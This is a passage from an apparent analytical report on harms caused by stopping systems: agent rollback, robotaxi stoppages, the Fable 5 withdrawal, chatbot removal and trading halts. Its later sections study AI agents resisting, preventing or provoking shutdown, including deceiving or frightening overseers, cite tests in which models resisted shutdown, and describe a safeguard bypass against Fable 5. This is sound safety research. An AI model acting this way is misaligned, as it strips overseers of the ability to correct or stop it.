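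To choose the right reversal, the software needs to know how each tool behaves. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools available through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software, and found that the standard's labels could not fully express any of the properties that reliable recovery requires. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes better labels and rates 536 tools on a five-level scale of reversibility. Its experiments with files, Git and a small database showed that a label is not enough, because recovery depended on whether something had saved the earlier state and on what had changed since.

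### Checkpoints

A rollback returns a system to a saved copy of its state, called a checkpoint. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's own information, which software can always roll back, from changes to the outside world, which it can roll back only in part. Wang and colleagues used a language model to analyse 95 failed agent runs and judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the original error would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

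*Planarian* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) combines checkpoints with compensating actions. The system saves the files and running processes on the agent's own machine and records how to reverse each supported change to a remote service. In tests that replayed recorded agent work, this added only about 1% to the time for system administration tasks and 3% for 50 database tasks. However, the system waits for any running command to finish before it takes a snapshot, and it assumes that nobody else is changing the remote data. The tests did not include hard stops in the middle of a command.

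### Recovery at different points in a change

Sah and colleagues tested faults that came before a change began, during it, or after it was complete but before the agent received confirmation. They ran each task twice from the same random seed, once normally and once with a deliberate fault, and counted recoveries only where the normal run had succeeded.

The results below are for four multi-step tasks that two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, attempted with different recovery methods.

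| Recovery method | Fault before the change | Fault during the change | Fault after the change, before confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the failed command | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Attach an identifier so that the service can spot a repeat | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Keep a local record of commands | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check the current state, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

Repeating a command is harmless if the agent is stopped before the change, because nothing has happened yet. Repeating it during the change duplicated its effects in more than 80% of trials under the first three methods. Checking first succeeded on only one task, a cloud deployment in which the agent could see that the new server already existed. On a storage task, the check did not detect the partial upload. On the Git task, the agent could see the problem but had no permitted way to fix it, because the lock file blocked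 the repair.

When confirmations were lost, the success rate with identifiers across 12 tasks rose from 33% to 97% if every service recognised the identifiers and ignored repeated requests. Ignoring repeats prevents a second payment after a restart, but it does not complete or reverse a half-finished change.

The faults in these tests are probably easier to recover from than a real hard stop, because the agent survived and could try to repair the damage. After a hard stop, a person or a new agent has to make the repairs, perhaps without knowing what the first agent intended. A new attempt can also cause more harm. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) warns of wrong changes and deletions that the original run never made, which a list of past commands would not show.

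There is less evidence about deliberate interruptions. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) interrupted web-browsing agents with new, revised or withdrawn instructions. Across six models, even capable agents often kept acting on outdated assumptions. But these agents continued running with a new goal, so the experiment measures how well they adapted, not the state a hard stop leaves behind.

### Permissions that expire

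An expiring permission limits the damage without any action by the agent. In the patching example, suppose each firewall closes automatically 5 minutes after it opens. The 15 open firewalls have been open for an average of 0.75 minutes when the hard stop comes, so the exposure is

15 × (5 − 0.75) ≈ 64 server-minutes.

This is about six times the exposure from letting the batch finish, but only a little over 1% of the 5,400 server-minutes in the original example. The harm is also no longer open-ended, but a transient with a known maximum length. The timer has to run on something the stop does not switch off, such as the firewall itself.

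*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) suggests a similar approach for tentative changes, which would cancel automatically after a time limit. The limit is hard to choose because some agent tasks take minutes and others take hours. A limit that is too short interrupts legitimate work and becomes an accidental hard stop, but a longer one leaves unfinished changes in place for longer.

### Reported cases

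Most of the evidence for these problems comes from experiments, but Khan searched the public bug trackers of the six frameworks and found 13 direct reports of stop or pause functions failing. Only two concerned cancellation, and in both the work continued afterwards, so these were failed stops, not transients. Six others concerned work that ran again when a paused run resumed, which is closer to damage caused by an interruption. Khan treats the total as a minimum, not an estimate of how often such failures happen. Bug trackers contain only what users notice and choose to report, and a user who finds a half-finished change may blame the agent's original mistake instead of the stop.

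## Stopping an AI service that others depend on

Cutting off an AI agent can leave work unfinished. A system that does a continuous job, such as driving a car or checking software for security flaws, can also cause trouble just by stopping. When a driverless car stops in a traffic lane, the vehicles behind it, including ambulances, have to go around it.

Designers usually give such a system an automatic fallback for when it cannot run normally. A self-driving car may brake where it is or pull over, and an online service may pass requests to an older model. The fallback is itself an action and can cause harm.

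Stopping a robotaxi service can leave passengers unable to get home, but it can also harm people who never depended on the service. An ambulance crew behind a stalled robotaxi, for example, faces a new hazard that lasts until somebody moves the car. That hazard can form the first part of a shutdown transient.

Both kinds of harm make people reluctant to stop a system. The essay *Can't we just unplug it?* compares widely used AI to institutions that are "too big to fail". Removing them damages other things people value, so those people have a reason to resist.

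### The Cruise accident of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The Cruise car hit her too, and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and started to pull over, with the woman pinned between the wheels. The car dragged her 20 feet (6 m). She survived with severe injuries.

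Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, investigated the cause. Before the collision, the car had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other vehicle, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three later errors that Exponent found. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her and got the car's own position wrong. As a result, the car pulled over when it should have made an emergency stop.

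Cruise commissioned this investigation and, as Koopman (2024) notes, published the technical part only in redacted form. Smith (2024) adds that Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that wrote the other part, had both Cruise and GM as clients. These facts cast more doubt on the findings about who at Cruise knew what than on the cause of the dragging, which Cruise also admitted to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. On 7 November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and told NHTSA that the updated version would have kept the car stationary.

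Pulling over is often sensible, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can be hit from behind. After a collision, whether it is sensible depends on how likely it is that someone is under the car. If staying in the lane carries an expected harm of 1 unit and driving off with a person underneath causes 1,000, pulling over is better only when the chance that someone is there is below 1 in 1,000. The chance is far higher just after a car has hit a pedestrian, but the Cruise software had misclassified the situation and applied the response for a different one.

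The manoeuvre has the shape of a shutdown transient when measured from the moment the car began to move again and compared with a car that stayed put. The hazard rose at once, and would have fallen below that of the stationary car once the moving car reached the kerb, out of the way of traffic. But the woman was injured during the rise, and nothing later could reverse her injuries. Nobody had deliberately stopped the car, so the fault lay in an automatic fallback.

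The accident also suggests that a staged stop is not always gentler than a hard one. The stage meant to move the car to a safe place relied on the same software that had just failed to track the woman. If the car had stayed where it was, it would have blocked a lane for a while but done her no further harm.

Cruise did not recover from the accident, partly because of how the company reported it. Cruise initially told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, and left out that it had dragged her, according to documents described by Fortune (2024). California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise acknowledged that the state had cited this omission as one reason. The chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs, and the company laid off 24% of its staff. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

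### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

Two years later, a fleet in the same city caused trouble by not moving. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and disabled traffic lights. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had programmed its cars to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The company said they handled 7,000 dark signals successfully. But Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) explains that a car would occasionally request confirmation before proceeding, and during the power cut many cars did so at about the same time.

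Waymo's remote staff could not keep up with requests from the cars, and the power cut had also disrupted the mobile phone networks that the cars and staff need to reach each other. As an invented example of how quickly a backlog can grow, suppose 20 staff each answer one request a minute. On a normal evening, 5 requests arrive every minute and the cars hardly wait. If a power cut raises that to 30 a minute, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are standing in the road, and the newest will wait 15 minutes.

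The SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, later reported in a summary of a public hearing on the stoppage that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis had stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) puts the whole San Francisco fleet at about 1,000, so the larger figure may count some cars more than once. In at least 63 cases someone had to retrieve a car in person, and emergency crews removed at least two themselves.

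At least three of the cars directly hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. City officials said Waymo once took almost an hour to respond to them. The SFCTA's summary does not include the outcome for the ambulance's patient. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many cars each remote operator oversees, so outsiders cannot calculate the total obstruction or estimate how likely it is to recur.

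A single car that waits for confirmation at a dark junction reduces the chance of a collision and delays the drivers behind it by a minute or two. When hundreds of cars did this at once, they blocked streets that fire crews needed, and probably did more harm than the collisions they prevented would have done. Engineers who tested a single car would not have seen this problem. Philip Koopman, the safety expert who had analysed the Cruise accident, called the failure "entirely foreseeable" in a post quoted by Smart Cities Dive.

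Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon. The suspension was separate from the cars' automated decisions to wait, and it was probably right, since every further trip could have added another stalled car. It did not clear the cars already in the road, which tow trucks kept removing for hours. Waymo has since changed its driving software, given its emergency hotline staff more training and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

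### Mass stoppages in 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, stopped in the road in Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026), which doesn't explain what failed or why so many cars stopped together. Some stalled on overpasses and elevated roads, and Gioino (2026) reports that passengers were trapped for up to two hours. The doors could be opened in at least some cars, but The Republic reported that some passengers were afraid to get out in the middle lane of a ring road, with traffic passing on both sides.

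The stop put those passengers in real danger, but it is harder to say whether stopping was the wrong response. If the cars had lost something essential, such as the ability to detect other traffic, driving on could have been much worse than spending two hours in a middle lane. If they had only lost contact with a central computer and could still detect the road, they could have driven to the nearest exit before stopping. The police's explanation is consistent with either case.

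In a smaller stoppage in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Nobody reported an injury. A human-driven car with an empty battery would also have blocked the road, so we can learn little about fallbacks from the episode, except that a car needs some energy in reserve to move out of the way.

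Regulators have started to treat blocked emergency vehicles as a safety defect. In June 2026, Texas announced rules that require robotaxi companies to have a licence and an emergency response plan (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026). In July, NHTSA told the industry that a vehicle unable to deal safely with emergency crews endangers the public, and called companies to meetings by the end of the month to propose solutions. Emergency service leaders from cities including San Francisco and Austin thought driverless fleets, particularly Waymo's, were getting worse (Leong, *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances*, 2026).

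### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government forced the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models three days after their release. One, Fable 5, was for general use. The other, Mythos 5, used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model, wherever they were. The ban took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company therefore suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not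 cover, but kept its other models running.

Anthropic's customers lost the models with almost no notice. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) reports that sessions in progress began to fail and new requests went to an older model, Opus 4.8. Companies that had spent the week building Fable 5 into their agents got error messages. The reports of the withdrawal do not say whether any agent left a task half-finished.

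Access returned in stages. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported that on 26 June the government cleared Mythos 5 for about 100 named US organisations that run critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, nineteen days after the order.

People who defend computer systems against attack had the most to lose. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that nearly 150 security leaders, including executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the decision. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised the letter. The signatories argued that the restriction hurt defenders more than attackers. Some allied governments had also been relying on Mythos for cybersecurity work, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall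 and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

The use of an earlier version, Mythos Preview, suggests what they stood to lose. Anthropic said that about 50 organisations received it in April and used it to find more than 10,000 serious security flaws within weeks. It is less clear how much of this work stopped. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* says some American partners kept their access to the preview throughout, but no other outlet has confirmed this.

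No safety harm from the withdrawal is documented. The letter and the news reports warn of weaker defences, but none identifies a breach, accident or injury that resulted from the withdrawal. Such harm would be hard to detect, because the victim of an attack would have no way of knowing that a defender would otherwise have found the exploited flaw in the second half of June. But Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few organisations can have come to depend on it. The same order a year after release could have been far more disruptive.

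The withdrawal could still have been a shutdown transient. It was meant to make cyberattacks and espionage less likely, but it also removed a tool for defending against them, so the lost service counts towards Δh here. For two weeks neither defenders nor attackers had the models, and then only about 100 American organisations regained Mythos 5 before the controls ended. The sign of Δh over that period depends on whether losing the models hampered defenders or attackers more. Any lasting benefit would have to come from changes Anthropic made before the models returned.

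Anthropic changed a classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests. Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The improved classifier blocks their method in over 99% of cases. But when Anthropic tested older and weaker models on the same flaws, several could find all of them, and every model could write the same exploit code. On this evidence, blocking the method removed very little danger. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, although Anthropic says it will keep refining it to reduce these false alarms.

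Anthropic had a commercial interest in reaching that conclusion, and its tests address only part of the government's concern. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Reproducing Amazon's examples with weak models does not establish what a foreign intelligence service could do with Mythos 5, and the government has not published evidence that does.

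It is therefore unresolved whether the withdrawal was right, but the case for making it so abrupt looks weak. A day's notice would have let customers finish running work and switch models in an orderly way. It would also have given a hostile user one more day of access, on top of the three days that user had already had. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that the United States needs a clear, public process for restricting access to a model. Such a process would be a natural place to set how much notice customers get. In October 2026 the administration still had not published its framework for AI models, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

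### People attached to chatbots

Some people depend on AI systems emotionally. *Can't we just unplug it?* predicted that emotional dependence might cause as much resistance to switching AI systems off as economic dependence.

Replika, an AI companion app, was an early example. In February 2023 its maker removed erotic role-play without warning. Users wrote that their companion had become a different person, some described grief, and the moderators of one user forum posted links to suicide-prevention services. The company restored the feature for existing users the following month. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which many ChatGPT users had become attached to, with GPT-5. After users complained, it brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days.

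These accounts come from people who chose to post about their distress, so they are good evidence that some users suffered, but not of how many did or for how long. Both companies also reversed their stops within weeks, before the stops could provide a lasting benefit.

Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, tried to withdraw a feature gradually. On 29 October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chats by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit in steps. It is hard to judge whether this reduced distress, because the rule covered all users under 18 and left no similar group that lost access all at once for comparison.

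Withdrawing a companion chatbot fits the idea of a transient better than most of the robotaxi cases. A company may remove a chatbot because it fears for vulnerable users, and those same users may be most at risk in the days after it disappears. Spreading the withdrawal over four weeks should lower the peak risk, for the same reason that a gradual stop lowered the peak in the earlier formula, but it also exposes users to the original harm for four more weeks. That may be acceptable for a teenager who chats too much, but one whose chatbot is encouraging self-harm needs the conversation to end at once and a person to talk to.

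### Handing the work to people or to other systems

People may no longer be able to take over an AI system's work when it is stopped, although plans for stopping it often assume they will. Someone who mostly supervises an automatic system gets little practice at doing the job by hand, and research in aviation and medicine has found that performance can fall below its level before automation. An organisation may also have cut staff because the system was doing part of the work.

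Suppose an AI system in a hospital sorts X-rays. Sixty arrive each hour. The system clears 25 as normal, and radiologists, who can read up to 40 an hour, read the other 35. The hospital then discovers that the system is missing tumours and switches it off. All 60 now go to the radiologists, and a backlog grows by 20 an hour. After 8 hours, when a corrected version starts work, 160 X-rays are waiting. The radiologists can read only 5 more an hour than they receive, so clearing the backlog takes another 32 hours.

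This would be a shutdown transient if the late readings harmed more patients at first than the missed tumours would have, because the delay and the errors both add to the same hazard. The stop could still be right. How much harm it does depends heavily on spare capacity. If the radiologists could read 50 an hour, the backlog after 8 hours would be 80, which they would clear in under 5½ hours.

A separate emergency system can shut down a process, but it cannot keep the process running without the AI. In one field test, the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let an AI system control part of a chemical plant for 35 days. Chemical plants normally have independent safety equipment that can shut down a process whatever the control software does. This equipment protects against an explosion, but staff who want to keep the plant running for the next three days would have to control it by hand. The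 only good way to find out whether they can is to switch the AI off during a planned exercise and measure how long they take to steady the process.

Stopping one AI service can overload the others that take over its work. Suppose three companies run similar services of equal size, each at 70% of capacity. If a government orders one to close and its customers divide evenly between the other two, each of those would need to run at 105% of capacity. Some requests would fail, and customers' software might automatically resend them, adding to the load. The order would then disrupt the two remaining services as well. If all three had started at 60%, the remaining two would reach 90% and probably cope.

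In June 2026, the requests that Fable 5 could no longer answer went to Opus 4.8, with no reported overload. But Fable 5 was new, and most customers had been using older models the week before. The San Francisco power cut is the better warning. The backup there was a group of people who could handle the usual number of requests, but the power cut left hundreds of cars needing their help on the same evening.

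## When a system can anticipate being stopped

A planned stop can increase the danger before anyone carries it out, if the system expects the stop and changes its behaviour. A reactor cannot anticipate a stop. At Chernobyl, the power depended on the physical state of the core, and the operators' plan to press AZ-5 was not part of that state. People can respond to a plan in advance, so if a bank announces that it will freeze withdrawals on Friday, its customers will try to take their money out on Thursday.

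The definition of a shutdown transient leaves out this earlier hazard. To capture it, we have to compare a system that has a stop mechanism with the same system without one, in the period before anyone uses the mechanism:

anticipation effect = h_with(t) − h_without(t)

Anticipating a stop can also have a negative result. For example, workers who know the power will go off at noon may finish the dangerous part of a job by eleven.

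### Trading halts and the magnet effect

Stock markets offer the best measurements of anticipated stops, because exchanges record every trade and publish the triggers for a halt in advance. A market-wide circuit breaker stops trading once an index moves by a set percentage. US exchanges adopted one after the October 1987 crash to give investors time to think during a panic.

Investors who fear being unable to sell during a trading halt may sell before it, which pushes prices towards the trigger. Economists call this the magnet effect. In a 1994 model by the economist Subrahmanyam, traders who would otherwise have spread their sales over time sell sooner as the price approaches the trigger. This makes prices swing more and a halt more likely.

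China introduced a circuit breaker on 1 January 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On 4 January the index reached the first trigger at 1:12 p.m. and the second at 1:33 p.m., about six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it reached the first at 9:42 a.m. and the second at 9:58 a.m., a minute after trading resumed. That was China's shortest trading day ever, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China stocks plunge to a halt after just 14 minutes of trading* (2016). BOFIT (2016) reported that the regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening and said it had amplified volatility.

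When the market reopened after each first halt, investors knew that a further fall of two percentage points would end trading for the day. Analysts quoted in DW's *China shares trade suspended* thought the fear of being unable to sell had made the circuit breaker counterproductive. The timing fits the magnet effect, but prices might have fallen quickly anyway.

Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, looked for the effect in contracts that track the index. They detected sudden price jumps in 0.48% of one-minute intervals in the ten trading days before the circuit breaker took effect, and in 1.60% on the four days with it. The average jump was also more than twice as large on those four days. Each percentage point the index moved closer to the 5% trigger raised the chance of a jump in the next minute by about 1.2 percentage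 points. They found no such relationship in a comparison period with a similar fall but no circuit breaker.

Other signs of a magnet effect were missing. Even close to the trigger, the next price movement was downward only about half the time, and ordinary volatility did not rise significantly. The result for jumps is also fragile, because the model estimated the effects of 15 variables from only ten jumps. The analysis left out everything after the first halt on each day, including the minutes in which prices fell fastest.

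*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models the same market with and without a circuit breaker. Investors can't adjust their holdings during a halt, so they become less willing to own shares as one approaches, and the price has to fall further to attract buyers. The model therefore predicts that volatility and trading volume will rise near the trigger. Both did in data on US stock index futures from 2013 to 2020, according to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. But a US circuit breaker was in force throughout those years, and volatility tends to rise in any large fall, so the data alone cannot show how much of the increase the circuit breaker caused.

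The US circuit breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, each time after a 7% fall. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market "without causing harm" (*Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group*, 2021). WFE, the exchanges' international trade body, found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts, the opposite of a magnet effect. Both bodies represent the exchanges that operate such halts. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy thought that prices had fallen faster as they neared the threshold, but cautioned that it was hard to establish what would have happened otherwise. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after one second, so investors had little time to react to an approaching trigger.

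The wider literature is divided too. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) lists 33 empirical studies, of which 21 found a magnet effect and 12 did not. Most concern limits on individual stocks. The two that examined China's 2016 circuit breaker reached different conclusions, and a few studies found prices moving away from the limit. Expecting a halt can therefore speed up a fall, but not reliably. The risk is probably greatest when the trigger is close to the size of ordinary price movements. Chen told Vereckey that a tight threshold was "likely to backfire", and China's was tighter than that of the United States, even though Chinese prices normally move more.

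### Why an AI system might act before a stop

The argument that an AI system could also respond to an expected stop has four premises, all open to dispute: the system has aims, a stop would frustrate them, the system can foresee the stop, and acting early or drastically would serve its aims.

In this argument, an aim is an outcome that the system's choices consistently promote. Current AI models may have no stable aims, since rewording their instructions can change what they pursue. But the argument may hold even if aims are short-lived. If an agent spends six hours on a task, its aim only has to last that long for a stop in the fifth hour to interfere with it.

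Tests don't reliably show whether models have such aims. In experiments that Schlatter and colleagues published in 2025, some models resisted being shut down. These results could overstate the danger, because a model that resists may only be putting an instruction to finish its task ahead of an instruction to allow the shutdown, or imitating stories about AI from its training text. They could also understate it, because a model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use.

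*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) is the classic statement of the second premise. It argues that an agent with almost any goal can achieve more of it by continuing to operate, which gives the agent an incentive to prevent its own shutdown. But "almost any goal" refers to the goals an agent could conceivably have, and developers choose from a much narrower range. They can train an agent to treat a task as properly finished when its user calls it off. The dispute is then about how reliably training produces that goal instead of a similar one that leaves out the user's wishes.

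Whether a system can anticipate being stopped depends on what it knows and can work out. Soares and colleagues accept that it is easy to make a simple program obey a shutdown button, but say the difficulty begins when an agent can consider options such as disabling the shutdown code. Designers could try to keep the timing of a stop unpredictable, which would make it harder for an agent to act at the last moment. Subrahmanyam later suggested adding randomness to trading halts for a similar reason. But an agent that knows a stop is possible could still take precautions at any time.

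Whether an agent gains by acting early to avoid a stop depends on how likely it is to succeed and what it would lose by trying. An attempt may alarm the people in charge and lead them to stop it sooner, so a weak agent might do better by cooperating. This is limited reassurance, because the calculation changes as the agent becomes more capable. Soares and colleagues warn of an agent that behaves as its programmers intend only until it is powerful enough to avoid correction.

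Evidence from markets supports a milder version of the argument, in which the system only hurries. Investors in Shanghai made the fall worse by selling sooner, without disabling the circuit breaker. An AI agent that expects to lose access in ten minutes might likewise delete a company's old records before checking that the new copies are complete. It would not be resisting the stop, and people might see nothing wrong until they examined the records.

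Even if we reject the whole argument, some AI systems may still be hard to stop. *Can't we just unplug it?* treats an incentive to avoid shutdown separately from the practical obstacles to it. A system with no aims can be hard to switch off, for instance because it acts too fast for people to respond or because copies of it are running in many places.

### Agents that value being shut down

One apparent remedy is to give the agent a reason to welcome the stop. Soares and colleagues tested this idea in a study of corrigibility. A corrigible agent, as they define it, tolerates or assists attempts to correct it, does not deceive or manipulate the people correcting it, repairs or reports broken safety measures, and builds only agents that people can also correct.

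Their model has three steps. The agent acts, people either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. They then look for a goal that meets five requirements:

- The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent the press.
- It has no incentive to cause the press.
- Any agents it creates obey shutdown commands too.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

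The second and third requirements pull against each other, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that finishing a task is worth 100 to the agent and that people have a 20% chance of pressing the button. For a cost of 10, which it bears only if it keeps running, the agent can deceive people into thinking all is well and cut that chance to 5%. For the same cost, it can alarm them and raise the chance to 60%. The best choice depends on how much the agent values being shut down:

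| Value of shutdown | Leave people alone | Prevent the press | Cause the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **80** | 85.5 | 36 |
| 100 | **100** | 90.5 | 96 |
| 150 | **110** | 93 | 126 |

The honest choice, in bold, is best for the agent only in the middle row. The agent does best by preventing shutdown if shutdown is worth too little, and by provoking it if it is worth too much. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent unable to press the button itself might deliberately do harm so that people will press it. The agent's effort to get itself shut down would then increase the hazard before the stop.

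An agent that values staying off also has a reason to prevent people from restarting it. It might damage its own computers before shutting down, or try to disable anyone who could switch it back on. Designers could reward only the act of shutting down, whatever happens afterwards, but they would have to be sure the agent had learned exactly that goal.

*Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) defends building AI systems that seek shutdown, and argues that designers can overcome the problem of such systems manipulating people into shutting them down. It is hard to do this and also make the agent useful. An agent that can switch itself off freely has no reason to manipulate anyone, but it also has no reason to do any work first. If it has to complete a task before it can shut down, then whenever the task is hard, frightening people into pressing the button may be easier.

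Soares and colleagues also examined a way to keep the agent in the middle row as circumstances change, based on an idea of Stuart Armstrong's called utility indifference. When someone presses the button, the agent receives its value for shutting down plus a correction:

correction = expected value of the normal goal if nobody presses − expected value of shutdown if somebody does

The agent then expects the same value whether or not someone presses the button, so it will not give up anything, however small, to change the chance of a press. But it also won't give up anything to make sure a shutdown works. In one of the paper's examples, an agent writing the software for heavy machinery on a building site would not accept even a slight delay to make the machines halt safely when someone presses the button.

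The correction creates a second problem. The agent rates each action by how well its normal goal would go if nobody pressed the button. Suppose it gains 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5. But if the agent built an arm that pressed the button whenever the coin landed tails, the button would stay unpressed only after heads. The agent therefore values this plan at 10, even though the arm has no effect on the coin. An agent that cannot reach its button might instead commit itself to doing something destructive after every disappointment, so that people shut it down.

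No design in the paper met all five requirements. The paper suggested that reasoning about what would have happened if the button had not been pressed might solve the coin problem, but it identified no easy way to make the agent care whether its shutdown works. Later theory confirms that indifference removes the agent's incentive to control the shutdown instruction, but does not show that indifference gives the agent any reason to preserve equipment it needs only during a shutdown.

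### What interruptions teach a learning agent

An agent can also learn to avoid stops without planning to, if its experience shows that some activities lead to interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it in. Ignoring travel time, outdoor work now earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside. The interruptions unintentionally discourage outdoor work because they become part of the experience the robot learns from.

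Orseau and Armstrong's solution treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. While it lasts, the agent follows a substitute set of instructions, such as to stand still. They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it eventually learns to act as well as possible on the assumption that no more will come. In symbols,

V_best(t) − V_learned(t) → 0 as t grows,

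where V is the reward the agent can expect from time t onwards without further interruptions. V_best is the most that any behaviour could earn from the situation the agent has reached, and V_learned is what its own behaviour would earn.

Whether a learner meets this condition can depend on a small detail in how it updates its estimates. Suppose the robot is at the warehouse door, where its best next action is worth 10, the forced action is worth 0, and people interrupt it 80% of the time. Q-learning, a standard method, updates its estimate using the value of the best available action, which is 10. Sarsa, another method, uses the value of the action the robot takes next, so its estimate averages 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2, and the robot learns to avoid the door. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. A modified Sarsa that leaves forced actions out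 of its updates does meet the condition.

The proofs for these methods assume a limited number of situations, each reachable from every other, and an agent that keeps trying every action. Constant interruptions could prevent that exploration, so the button must sometimes fail, with a probability that shrinks towards zero over time. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, about 7% of presses would still fail after a million steps. Designers can choose a schedule with far fewer failures, but even a small chance of failure is strange in an emergency stop.

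Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker result, about average performance over time, for an idealised agent that can learn to act well in any predictable environment a computer could simulate. They offer it as a counter-example to the claim that a superintelligent agent would necessarily resist shutdown, and it does show that great capability alone doesn't imply resistance. But no computer could run this agent, and the result depends on the agent being built to learn in a particular way.

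It is unclear how much of this applies to current AI models. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether designers could easily make "policy-search" methods safely interruptible, and developers commonly use such methods to train language models by trial and error. The theory also assumes that designers have specified the right reward. An agent with the wrong reward could be safely interruptible and still do harm when nobody interrupts it.

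Ignoring future interruptions can also make a stop less safe, because an agent that acts as if it will never be stopped again has no reason to keep its work in a condition where people can safely abort it. Orseau and Armstrong raise this problem for planned stops, such as an hour's interruption at two o'clock every morning. The agent should not resist such a stop, but it should prepare its tasks so that the interruption does as little damage as possible. They thought this might need a completely different solution, because the agent would have to plan its work around the stop without gaining a reason to avoid it.

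## How AI stop functions are required, built and tested

Factory machines raised the choice between an abrupt stop and a prepared one long before AI agents did. A circular saw that loses power simply slows down, but an electromagnet carrying scrap steel drops its load. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, therefore distinguishes three categories of stop:

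- Category 0 removes power from the moving parts immediately.
- Category 1 uses the power to bring the machine to a halt, then removes it.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a halt and leaves the power on, so that it can hold its position.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, and the designer chooses between them after assessing the machine's risks. Category 2 doesn't qualify because it leaves the power on, so the machine could start moving again. For an AI agent, a hard stop corresponds to category 0 and a staged stop to category 1. Pausing an agent while its passwords and tools still work is closer to category 2, so by the standard's logic a pause button alone would not be an emergency stop.

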